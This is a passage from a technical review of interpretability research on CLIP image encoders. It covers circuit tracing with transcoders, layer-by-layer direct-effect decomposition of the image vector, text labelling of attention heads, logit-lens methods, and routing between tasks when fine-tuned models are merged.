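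MassFlow peaked at layers 0–1 and 4–5, counted from 0, and fell sharply after layer 6. Features for colours, shapes and other visual properties dominated at every depth, even as object, abstract and textual features gradually increased. But when researchers count neurons, colour labels almost disappear from CLIP's last block. The results may differ because icons are flat and schematic, which may favour simple features, and because MassFlow weights each feature by its contribution instead of counting all features equally.

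The fall after layer 6 means that little of the credit passes through late MLP features. Earlier features can affect the answer without them, because their output stays in the residual stream. The analysed paths had an average length of about four, so they skipped most of the layers. Attention in the late layers still writes most of the final representation directly, but attention heads are not nodes in these circuits and get no credit of their own. MassFlow is therefore better evidence of where useful visual information enters the MLP features than of where an object or idea becomes readable.

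The similarity between the words for each feature and the word for the answer also didn't rise steadily along each path. On some paths it rose towards the end, but on others it stayed flat, peaked early, or fell and then recovered.

To test whether the circuits affect the model's answers, they added noise to the features that carry the most MassFlow. At the second-highest noise level, disturbing the features that carry half of the MassFlow cut the probability of the correct answer about sevenfold. Disturbing equal numbers of features outside the circuit had almost no effect, but this may be a weak control because around 95% of features are inactive on any given image.

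With only the circuit left, the score was close to that of a model with no features at all. Restoring the most active 3% of features outside the circuit brought back about half of the original score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. The transcoders have 589,824 features in total, so if the 4% refers to all the features outside the circuit, it is more than 23,000 features, compared with an average of 162 in a circuit. Restoring outside features around a random circuit of the same size did not recover the score, so the traced features are necessary but far from a complete account.

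*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) found the densest connections in CLIP's deep layers, which seems to contradict the MassFlow result. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. The strength of a connection depends on how well one feature's output direction matches the other's input direction, multiplied by how often both are active. Strong connections between two late features don't imply that much of the credit for an answer passes through them. The studies also used different CLIP models and images, so they don't settle which layers contribute most to CLIP's answers.

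### Why combining features takes several layers

The circuits suggest why simple features appear before complex ones. In the first block, an MLP step can compute an edge feature from the token for a patch on the left edge of a ball, but it can't compute "round", which depends on other patches. Attention can bring in information from those patches, but only what their tokens already contain. So the edge features have to exist before attention can gather them, and an MLP step has to turn them into "round" before a later block can combine roundness with stripes. An object feature that needs four such combinations in a row can't appear before the fourth block.

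This sets only a minimum depth, and it doesn't explain why colour features become rarer. A network might also use a shortcut, such as identifying a tennis ball from its fuzzy texture alone.

Some of CLIP's smaller circuits fit the explanation well. A layer-4 feature that responds to background at the bottom of the picture draws on two layer-3 features, one for the bottom position and one for objects. A layer-2 colour feature influences the object feature. Within the first few layers, features for lines at different angles also combine into features for curves. In both cases, the later feature depends on information that none of its inputs supplies alone.

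Chen and colleagues tested larger sets of connections. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they took the ten earlier features most strongly connected to the class and replaced each with its average value. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while removing random features did not reduce it. Object recognition clearly depends on these features. The test is weaker evidence for a progression from simple to complex, because the ten could include object parts from late layers as well as colours from early ones.

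Errors in early layers also do more harm when later layers build on them. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP steps of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with sparse approximations. The original model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 61.65%. Replacing layers 7 to 11 (counting from 0) gave 62.08%, but replacing all 12 layers gave 51.12%. Replacing all 12 for the class token alone gave 61.74%, so the damage came from the patch tokens, where edges and parts would have to be assembled. The larger replacement also introduced more errors, however, so the drop isn't due to depth alone.

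The details of one well-known circuit weaken the case that simple features are combined into objects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how the supervised ViT represents a Granny Smith apple, from green colour in layers 0 to 5, through round shapes at layer 6, to a feature for that variety of apple at layer 9. But for seven of the ten steps between layers, the strongest connection joins a feature to its closest match in the next layer, so most of these connections carry a feature forward rather than build a new one.

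Two features seem to combine between layers 3 and 4. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a layer-4 feature, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62, although another single feature is closer, at 0.68. The step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the apple feature appears, relies heavily on the error node, which is the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to capture. The circuit therefore only partly explains how the apple feature forms.

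### Tidy circuits and what they leave out

Almost any circuit this method finds will also start with something simple and end with something complex, such as a path from colour to shape to object, because the method only draws connections from one layer to the next and the early layers contain many colour and texture features. The diagrams show how composition could work, but the evidence that the connections matter comes from the ablations.

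Each of the object circuits above comes from one image, and researchers choose which circuits to show. Averaging over a class doesn't easily solve this, because the model may use different features for two pictures of the same object. The researchers and 16 non-specialists also generally found features harder to interpret in the middle layers, where shapes should be turning into objects, than in the early and late layers.

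Circuit research in general has similar problems. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses evidence that one behaviour can have several valid circuits, and that small changes in how researchers remove features can greatly change how faithful a circuit appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs, and that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary.

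Results that don't depend on one attractive diagram are more convincing. In the residual replacement model's circuits of 100 features per layer, images of the same class shared more features in later layers, while images of different classes continued to share few. This held for all three encoders, and the comparison didn't require naming the features. Chen and colleagues avoid relying on one image by reading connections from the transcoder's weights, although they still use images to see which features are active together. Their example for a single school bus in CLIP also goes from "blue" and "grid" through wheels and windows to the whole vehicle.

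The role of attention has the least direct support. The residual replacement model skips the attention steps and averages the tokens, so its circuits can't show which patch supplied an edge or when the information moved. Transcoders describe the MLP steps rather than attention. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) instead traces connections in the ViT's own computation graph, and finds circuits for individual classes and for CLIP's errors on pictures containing misleading text. A direct test of the explanation would block attention between an object's patches at chosen layers and check which later features fail to appear.

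## Which layers write CLIP's final image representation

Circuit analysis follows features from one layer to the next, while another approach starts with the final image vector and traces it back to the layers that wrote it. Gandelsman and colleagues introduced this approach for CLIP in 2023, and much of the later work on CLIP's attention heads and neurons builds on their method. They used three OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images: a ViT-B/16 with 12 blocks, a ViT-L/14 with 24 and a ViT-H/14 with 32.

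### Splitting the output into a sum

Each block adds an attention output and an MLP output to the residual stream. For the class token, block l computes

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l,

where a_l is what attention adds and m_l is what the MLP adds. Starting from the initial class token z₀ and applying this to all L blocks gives

z_L = z₀ + Σ a_l + Σ m_l.

The encoder then multiplies z_L by the projection matrix P. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up, so the image vector is

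u = Pz₀ + Σ Pa_l + Σ Pm_l.

For a 24-block encoder, this sum has 49 terms: one for the initial token, 24 for attention and 24 for the MLPs. Each term is a vector in the joint image-text space and is the direct effect of its component.

The normalisation before the projection complicates this because it subtracts the average of the token's numbers and divides by their spread, both of which depend on the whole sum. Gandelsman and colleagues fix both values at those from the intact run, which makes the normalisation another linear step, so the terms add up exactly to the image vector. But a real change to one layer would also change the spread, which would slightly rescale all the other terms.

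CLIP classifies an image as "dog" rather than "cat" if u has a larger dot product with the text vector for "dog" than with the one for "cat" (both text vectors have length 1). The difference between the two dot products is again a sum, with one number for each component.

### Why the ablation uses averages

A term can be large but have no influence on the answer if it is the same for every image. Mean-ablation removes only the part that varies between images. The table shows an invented encoder with three terms. Each number is a term's contribution to the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores (dog minus cat), so a positive total means "dog".

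| Image | Initial token | MLPs | Attention | Total | Total with MLPs averaged | Total with attention averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | −5 | 5.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Dog B | −5 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Cat A | −5 | 5.1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Cat B | −5 | 4.9 | −2 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.1 |

The intact encoder classifies all four images correctly. Replacing the MLP term with its average, 5, changes none of the answers. Replacing the attention term with its average, 0, makes the encoder misclassify Dog B as a cat and Cat A as a dog, so accuracy falls to 50%. Setting the MLP term to zero would also reduce accuracy to 50%, because every total would become negative. That would wrongly suggest that the MLPs distinguish dogs from cats, when they only add a constant that the initial token cancels.

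### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs at once with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot accuracy fell by between 1 and 3 points:

| Encoder | Intact | All MLP direct effects averaged | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

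They then did the same to the attention layers, starting with the first and adding one layer at a time. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers (20 to 23 in ViT-L, counting from 0), where it dropped sharply. In ViT-L, the first 20 attention layers therefore add almost nothing directly that helps classify the image.

The MLP in the last block has only a direct effect on the output, because only the normalisation and the projection come after it. Its neurons therefore have little influence on ImageNet classification. Dorszewski and colleagues found many object labels for neurons in the last block. If their CLIP model behaves like these three, those labels describe what the neurons respond to but explain little about how CLIP classifies images.

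### Naming what each head writes

An attention layer's output is itself a sum over its heads, so each head has its own direct effect. The last four layers of ViT-L have 64 heads. Each one's contribution lies in the joint space, where CLIP can compare it with text. Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan to find a set of descriptions for each head:

1. Record the head's direct contribution to the image vector for many images.
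2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs. ChatGPT wrote most of the 3,498 descriptions in the main pool.
3. Compute the dot product of every description with every recorded contribution, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and from all the remaining descriptions.
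5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set is large enough.

Step 3 uses variation for the same reason that the ablation uses averages. It ranks a description with dot products of 0, 0, 3 and 1 on four images above one with 2, 2, 2 and 2, because the second doesn't distinguish the images. Step 4 prevents near-synonyms from filling the list. For example, once the algorithm has chosen "red", "scarlet" explains little of the remaining variation.

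Some heads in ViT-L turned out to have a clear theme:

| Head | Theme | Two of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L20.H4 | Number of people | "Image with a pair of subjects"; "Image with a trio of friends" |
| L21.H11 | Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22.H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch"; "An isosceles triangle" |
| L22.H7 | Seasons | "Serene winter wonderland"; "Crisp autumn leaves" |
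| L22.H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "The number fifteen" |
| L20.H3 | Unclear | "Image snapped in Spain"; "A breeze" |

The themes include colour, texture and shape as well as animals, objects and places, so the last four layers write both simple and complex properties into the output. Colour may first become available in early layers, but the final vector gets its colour information from late attention heads.

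To test whether the descriptions capture what the heads contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that its descriptions could express and replaced all other terms with their averages. With 60 descriptions per head, ViT-L's accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This result is limited evidence, because a head in this model can write in only 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions of almost any kind would cover most of them. The ChatGPT descriptions also gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60, which is more informative.

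Heads without a clear theme, such as L20.H3, may have no single role, or the pool of descriptions may lack the right one. Some may have a coherent role only in combination with other heads. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and measured the share of heads for which at least three descriptions matched one property. The share was 56% for the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B but only 17% for the ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. Size made much less difference in OpenAI's original models, where the share was 45% for ViT-L and 35% and 44% for the two ViT-B models. Head roles found in one CLIP model may therefore not carry over to another, even one of the same size.

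### Removing the heads that write location

If a head writes location into the image vector, removing that head should make CLIP less dependent on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

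They used the TextSpan descriptions to identify heads related to geographic location or the setting of the image, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Encoder | Intact | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed | Points gained over intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 11.9 |
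| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.1 |

In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst group, landbirds over water, rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%, while the two groups with natural backgrounds changed by no more than a percentage point. The result supports the head labels, since nobody trained the model further or used Waterbirds to choose the heads. However, the method did require knowing in advance that the background was the misleading cue.

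In ViT-L, the best of five random removals gained 10 points, a surprisingly large share of the 25 points gained by removing the labelled heads. Removing the labelled heads still did 15 points better than this demanding baseline, but in the other two encoders it did only 5 and 6 points better. Those two encoders also lost accuracy on waterbirds over water, where the background had been helping. In ViT-H, accuracy on that group fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

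### Reading head roles from the weights

TextSpan needs a large set of images, so its descriptions depend partly on which images someone chose. The 2026 paper *From Weights to Concepts* avoids this by examining a head's weights instead of its activity. The method is called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). It starts with the head's value-output matrix W, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simpler pieces:

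W = Σ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ.

Each uⱼ is a direction the head reads from the residual stream, vⱼ is the direction it writes in response, and σⱼ is the strength of the connection. A head in ViT-L has 64 such pairs, so the last four layers have 4,096.

SITH projects each writing direction into the joint space and describes it with a few entries from ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million words and phrases. One entry is often not enough. For example, a direction that stands for a red apple needs both "red" and "apple" if the collection has no entry for "red apple". The algorithm first picks the phrase closest to the direction. Each further phrase must fit what is still unexplained and be similar in meaning to the phrases already chosen. Without the similarity requirement, the list fits the direction more closely but is harder to understand.

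TextSpan and SITH often agree, although SITH doesn't use a head's activity. In L20.H4, which TextSpan linked to the number of people, the strongest writing direction matches "two girls" and "comedy duos". In the season head L22.H7, it matches "late december" and "barren trees in winter". SITH also finds themes that are hard to see in TextSpan's lists. For L23.H11, TextSpan's top five descriptions mix two letters of the alphabet with "A fin" and "Unusual angle", while SITH finds directions for particular letters.

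A colour head also appears in the last block of all three standard encoder sizes examined, at layer 11 in ViT-B/32, 23 in ViT-L/14 and 31 in ViT-H/14, counting from 0. Here too, matching layers by their distance from the end works better than matching them by number.

For Waterbirds, a language model rated how strongly each of the 4,096 directions related to background or location, and the researchers set σⱼ to zero for directions rated at least 3 out of 5. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. In the same set-up, zeroing whole heads chosen with TextSpan gave 68.0%. The original TextSpan experiment replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and reached 72.9%, so removing individual directions has no clear advantage over removing whole heads on this test.

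The paper calls SITH data-free, but one step uses images. CLIP's image and text vectors cluster in separate regions of the joint space, and SITH corrects for this by subtracting an average image vector computed from the CC12M dataset. The weights also show only what a head can write. How often the head writes it depends on the images and on where the head attends. SITH can also describe how fine-tuning changes a head.

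### What a direct effect leaves out

An early layer can be indispensable and still have a direct effect close to zero. In the invented example, suppose attention contributes 2 for Dog A because an MLP in an early block detected fur. Mean-ablating that MLP's direct effect leaves the 2 in place, because the calculation uses the attention output from the intact run. If the MLP had been missing from the start, the 2 might have been 0. The result for the last four attention layers therefore shows where CLIP writes its final image representation, but the information they write may have been computed in earlier layers.

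The earlier layers clearly matter, as the drop in accuracy showed when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced their MLPs with approximations.

In their later study of MLP neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues measured one kind of indirect effect. A neuron writes to the tokens, a later attention head carries the result to the class token, and from there it goes straight to the output. They call this the second-order effect. For neuron n in layer l, it is

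φₙ = Σ pᵢ · αᵢ · (P W wₙ),

summed over all tokens i and all attention heads in later layers. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, αᵢ is the attention that the head pays from the class token to that token, wₙ is the vector that the neuron writes, and W is the head's value-output matrix. The first two factors depend on the image, and the part in brackets is fixed.

In ViT-B/32, these effects matter most in blocks 9 to 11 (layers 8 to 10 counting from 0). In ViT-L/14, the largest drop in accuracy from ablating them was smaller, and the losses were spread over more layers.

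Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time. The direction lies in the joint image-text space, so text can describe it. Many neurons had several unrelated meanings, such as one in layer 9 that writes towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car.

Such overlaps should lead to predictable mistakes, and Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by generating pictures that contained the misleading concepts. About 23% of the dog pictures meant to look like deer to CLIP fooled it, compared with less than 1% when they chose the neurons at random. On four other pairs of classes, between 5% and 8% of the pictures succeeded. The descriptions therefore capture something CLIP uses, though most of the pictures failed.

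The second-order effect leaves out any change a neuron makes to where later heads attend, and any path through a later MLP. An edge detector in block 2 probably works through a long chain of attention and MLP steps, so it would score low on this measure too. Removing the neurons and rerunning the model would include every path, but self-repair would hide some of the effect, so this method would also underestimate what early layers contribute.

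### Applying the final projection to earlier layers

The training loss compares the final image vector with text, so it directly shapes the projection P and whatever the late layers write into that vector. This makes text labels most reliable for direct effects from the last few layers. It is tempting to label earlier layers in the same way, by taking the class token after block l and applying the final normalisation and projection:

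lens(z_l) = P · LN(z_l).

For language models, this technique is called the logit lens. The true output is P · LN(z_l + everything later blocks add), so the lens amounts to deleting all the later blocks. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda) describes it this way and applies it to a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, passing each patch token through the classifier that normally receives only the class token. For a photograph of a cat, the lens showed a dog just before block 9 and a cat only just before block 10.

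The network may have had information about the cat well before block 10. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the logit lens can miss such information in language models. What later layers add has a nonzero average, so leaving it out shifts every prediction. Layers can also represent the same feature in different directions, so a projection fitted to the last layer may misread an earlier one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

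Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the vector with a learned matrix and a learned offset for each layer:

tuned lens(z_l) = lens(A_l z_l + b_l).

Training adjusts A_l and b_l until the predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens recovered sensible predictions from much earlier layers of GPT-Neo. Joseph and Nanda list a tuned lens for ViTs as an open problem.

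A poor match is also easy to mistake for a finding, because some word is always the nearest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers of language models are mostly words outside the thousand most common. This is probably because there are tens of thousands of such words, so predictions close to random would mostly fall among them. The risk is at least as great for CLIP with a list of over a million phrases. Even when a match is good, *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top prediction, and that information they do use may never appear near the top.

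The problem seems to affect even CLIP's last few layers. In *From Weights to Concepts*, the descriptions fit the writing directions better and were easier to understand with each layer from 20 to 23 of ViT-L. The paper suggests this is because earlier features are simpler and have fewer words to describe them, and because the final projection suits earlier layers less well. Only the first reason concerns what the layers represent. The second means that any study that measures meaning with the final projection will tend to find more of it in late layers. The neuron labels from Dorszewski and colleagues avoid this bias because they come from the images that activate a neuron, not from projecting the neuron's output.

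Similar care is needed in interpreting *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023), which applied the final classifier to every block of several supervised ViTs. It scored each token by the rank of the correct class, from 0 for last place to 1 for first. The average score rose with depth in every model, for both the class token and the patch tokens. But the paper also cites earlier work in which linear probes could identify the class from the class token in early layers. A probe is trained separately for each layer, so it can detect class information that the final classifier misses.

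Comparisons within a single layer are safer, because the projection fits all the tokens there equally well or badly. Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patch tokens in the last block of a ViT-B/32. When they blocked attention between patches throughout the network, this fell to 0.12%. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token made no difference. The patches therefore need information from one another to represent the object, which supports the idea that attention helps to combine simple features. Because they blocked every layer at once, the test doesn't show which layers need this exchange.

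A learned translation can also connect CLIP's text encoder to vision models that have no text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) splits such a model's output into components and learns a separate matrix to translate each one. Training adjusts the matrices so that the translated components add up to roughly CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each matrix close to a rotation, which limits how much the translation can distort the component.

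Researchers still disagree about how early images and text align in models that combine the two. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) cites studies that find alignment only from the middle layers and others that find it from the start. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest cases for early alignment. The researchers took the vector for a written concept at a given layer of Gemma 3, then adjusted an image until its vector at that layer matched. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season. But Gemma 3 is a language model that receives images through a separate vision encoder, so its layer 1 comes after all of that encoder's layers. The result doesn't imply that the first block of a CLIP image encoder is aligned with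 text.

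## Routing between tasks: where fine-tuned updates become recognisable

Most of the experiments so far studied pretrained CLIP without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it for a task, such as recognising traffic signs, changes weights throughout the network, and these changes can be compared layer by layer. If early layers hold features that serve many tasks, the changes there should be similar for every task and should differ clearly only in deeper layers. Some model-merging methods use the activation at one layer to decide which task an image belongs to, so they depend on the tasks being distinguishable at that layer.

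### Adding up fine-tuned models

Model merging combines the weights of several networks into one, with little or no further training. Suppose an organisation has fine-tuned separate copies of the same CLIP encoder for car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Each copy takes up as much storage as the original, and someone has to know which copy suits each new image. A good merged model would handle all three tasks with one set of weights.

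The simplest way to merge the copies uses task vectors. The task vector for task i is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the pretrained weights, and merging adds all the task vectors to the pretrained model:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_pre, and θ_merged = θ_pre + α Σ τᵢ,

where α is a scaling factor.

Adding task vectors together preserves only part of the improvement from fine-tuning. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 on eight tasks, including car models, textures, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Pretrained CLIP averaged 48.3% accuracy, eight separately fine-tuned models averaged 92.8%, and a single model made by adding their task vectors averaged 70.8%. With 20 tasks, the combined model averaged only 60.5%, against 91.4% for separate models. The tasks interfere with one another. For example, if fine-tuning on one task raises a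 weight by 0.3 and fine-tuning on another lowers it by 0.3, the two changes cancel out when added.

### Task singular vectors

A layer's weights are mostly matrices, so the change that a task makes to each of them is also a matrix, Δ. Singular value decomposition splits it into simpler pieces, just as it does for an attention head's matrix:

Δ = Σ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ.

Here vⱼ is the reading direction, uⱼ is the writing direction, and σⱼ is again the strength. The roles of u and v are swapped from the notation for attention heads. The directions uⱼ and vⱼ are the task singular vectors.

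A few of these pieces produce most of the update's effect. When Crisostomi kept only the strongest 3% for each of 20 tasks, about 23 of the 768 pieces in a typical ViT-B matrix, mean accuracy fell by 1.5%.

TSV-Merge uses this to merge models more accurately. With T tasks, it keeps the strongest 1/T of each task's pieces, or 96 out of 768 when there are eight tasks. It then adjusts the directions so that those of different tasks are as close to perpendicular as possible, and adds everything up. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, so the adjustment would badly distort eight full sets of 768, but eight sets of 96 fit exactly. The ablations are consistent with this explanation. As a share of the separate models' accuracy, simply adding the task vectors scored 76.5%, discarding the weak pieces alone scored 75.2%, the adjustment alone scored 82.6%, and the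 two together scored 92.3%. With both steps, the merged ViT-B/32 reached 85.9% accuracy on the eight tasks.

### Choosing a task from one activation

TSV-Merge still applies the same weights to every image. Crisostomi, Zirilli and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, instead developed a method that picks the relevant tasks for each image. It has four steps:

1. The merged model processes the image, and the program records the activation z that enters one chosen layer.
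2. For each task, the program projects z onto the space spanned by that task's reading directions at the same layer. It measures how much of z is left over: rᵢ = ‖z − VᵢVᵢᵀz‖, where the columns of Vᵢ are the reading directions.
3. A softmax turns these residuals into weights, with the largest weight for the smallest residual. The program keeps the few tasks whose weights exceed a threshold.
4. The program adds only those tasks' changes to the pretrained model and processes the image again. Each remaining task has its own classifier, and the highest score among them decides the answer.

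For example, let z be (3, 4, 0), and suppose task A reads only the first axis and task B only the second. Projecting z onto A's axis gives (3, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 4, 0), a residual of 4. Projecting it onto B's axis gives (0, 4, 0) and leaves (3, 0, 0), a residual of 3. B has the smaller residual, so the softmax gives it the larger weight, 73% compared with 27% for A. With a threshold of 20%, the program would keep both tasks and use their classifiers to make the final choice.

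A change in the weights can help to recognise an image because gradient descent builds that change from the layer's inputs. When a layer computes y = Wx, the weight gradient for one training example is g xᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output, so gradient descent changes W by a sum of terms that each contain an input x. The reading directions of the total change are therefore combinations of the activations that the layer received during fine-tuning, and the activations of a new image of the same kind should lie close to the space they span. Practical optimisers rescale gradients and shrink weights, so this holds only approximately.

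The projection needs no images from the original tasks, which is useful for fine-tuned models downloaded from a public website. Crisostomi and colleagues did need data to choose where to apply it, because they compared layers by how accurately each identified the task. The method also needs twice the storage of a single model and two passes through the network.

### The best routing layer is late, but not for every task

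Average accuracy in identifying the task, across 20 tasks, was highest at layer 9 in both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, and MLP layers did slightly better than attention layers. In ViT-L/14 the best layer was 20. Layers are numbered from 0, so these are the tenth block of 12 and the twenty-first of 24. Both are in the last third of the network, although *MASS* describes the activations used for routing as coming from the middle. Two blocks follow the best layer in the smaller models and three in the larger one, so its position is fairly consistent across models whether measured as a fraction of depth or as distance from the end.

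Results differed widely between tasks, with a standard deviation as high as 40 percentage points at some layers. In ViT-B/32, the router recognised images from STL10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, particularly well at layers 3 to 5. For SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scenes, it did poorly at early layers and best at layers 9 to 11.

The result for scenes fits the usual order, but the STL10 result doesn't necessarily mean that layer 3 can recognise animals. The router has to identify which dataset an image comes from, and datasets differ in more than their subjects. STL10's photographs are only 96 pixels wide, so they must be enlarged for CLIP and probably look blurred, which an early layer could detect.

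A router can confuse datasets that look alike. MNIST contains handwritten digits, EMNIST adds letters, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, all in white on black. Crisostomi and colleagues describe how the updates for MNIST and EMNIST can dominate the directions for a light shape on a dark background, so that the router assigns Japanese characters to one of those two tasks. To prevent this, they leave out of the merged model any update too similar to one it already contains.

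They also found that a standard software library supplied EMNIST images rotated and flipped relative to MNIST. The models fine-tuned on the two sets were extremely similar, yet each performed very poorly on the other's images. Two updates can therefore be similar even when their tasks require different answers.

A layer that routes badly may still contain information about the task. Crisostomi compared the projection with a small network trained on labelled examples to predict the task from an image's features. On ViT-B/32 with 20 tasks, the network preserved 95.8% of the separate models' accuracy and the projection 90.9%, so the features evidently contain more information about the task than the projection extracts. Training a network like this at every layer would show whether early activations fail to distinguish the tasks, or whether only the main directions of the updates do.

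Much of the information used for routing is already present before fine-tuning. On eight tasks, ViT-B/32 preserved 98.2% of the separate models' accuracy when the router used the activation from the pretrained encoder, compared with 96.5% when it used the one from the merged encoder. On 20 tasks, the merged encoder did better, with 90.9% compared with 79.4%. Pretrained features seem to be enough for a few very different tasks, while the merged model helps when many tasks are similar. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) also selects the task with the smallest projection residual, but computes it from the pretrained encoder's feature vector.

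### Putting words to the updates

To find out what the routing directions mean, Crisostomi and colleagues decoded them with TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues developed for attention heads. For ViT-B/32 it gave these captions:

| Fine-tuning task | Caption at layer 10 | Caption at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | "Image of a car" | "Aerial view of a hamlet" |
| Textures | "Close-up of a textured mesh" | "Image with a penguin" |
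| Handwritten digits | "An image of the number 8" | "Photo taken in Santorini, Greece" |
| Satellite photographs | "Aerial view of a farmland" | "Rural windmill silhouette" |

Layer 21 of ViT-L/14 gave almost the same phrases as layer 10 of ViT-B/32. Captions for four other datasets, such as "An image of the number 4" and "Aerial view of an industrial area", also matched the kind of images in those datasets.

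The late-layer captions are fairly good evidence that these directions carry meaning, because nobody fitted the captions to the datasets, and unrelated directions would be unlikely to match their tasks so well in two encoders. However, there are only a few examples, and no score shows how well each phrase fits.

The reading directions also reflect a task's images more than what the model learned from them. The gradient argument predicts this, since the directions come from the activations that the training images produce. A direction that means "car" is useful for recognising that an image belongs to the car task, but the model needs something else to tell one make of car from another, because every image in the dataset shows a car.

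Crisostomi and colleagues conclude from the poor captions at layer 3 that early layers encode generic or low-level features, but the captions are weak evidence for this. If layer 3 represented colours and simple textures, and TextSpan could read them, the captions should have included colours and textures, since the list of descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues used contains plenty of both. Instead, the captions described specific things such as a penguin and a Greek island.

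A simpler explanation is that TextSpan relies on the joint image-text space, which suits early layers poorly, so directions in those layers can get meaningless captions whatever they represent. A better test than captions would be to collect the photographs whose layer 3 activations align most closely with each reading direction and check whether they share an obvious feature, such as a colour or texture.

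### Overlap between tasks, measured without words

A comparison of the updates themselves gives better evidence that early layers are shared. Crisostomi measured how much the tasks' directions overlap at each layer, using a score called singular task interference:

STI = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁.

U and V contain the writing and reading directions of all the tasks side by side, Σ contains their strengths, I is the identity matrix, and the outer bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. If every task's directions are perpendicular to every other task's, both brackets are zero and so is the score.

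The formula is easier to understand with two tasks that have one piece each. If the cosine of the angle between their writing directions is a, and the cosine between their reading directions is b, it reduces to

STI = |ab| (σ₁ + σ₂).

With a = b = 0.5 and both strengths equal to 2, the score is 1. If either the reading directions or the writing directions are perpendicular, the score is 0. By this measure, two tasks interfere only when they respond to similar inputs and change the output in similar or opposite ways.

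Across 20 tasks in ViT-B/32, interference was highest in the first blocks and lower in the deeper ones. This is consistent with early layers holding features that many tasks share, and it doesn't depend on the final text space. It may also be a reason to scale updates differently by depth.

The score has two weaknesses as a measure of sharing. Doubling the strengths doubles the score even if no angle changes, so larger updates in the early layers could produce part of the trend. The score also doesn't show what the shared directions represent. They might represent edges and colours, or something uninformative, such as the average activation that every photograph produces. The neuron labels are still the better evidence for colours and textures in particular.

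### How clearly each layer separates the tasks

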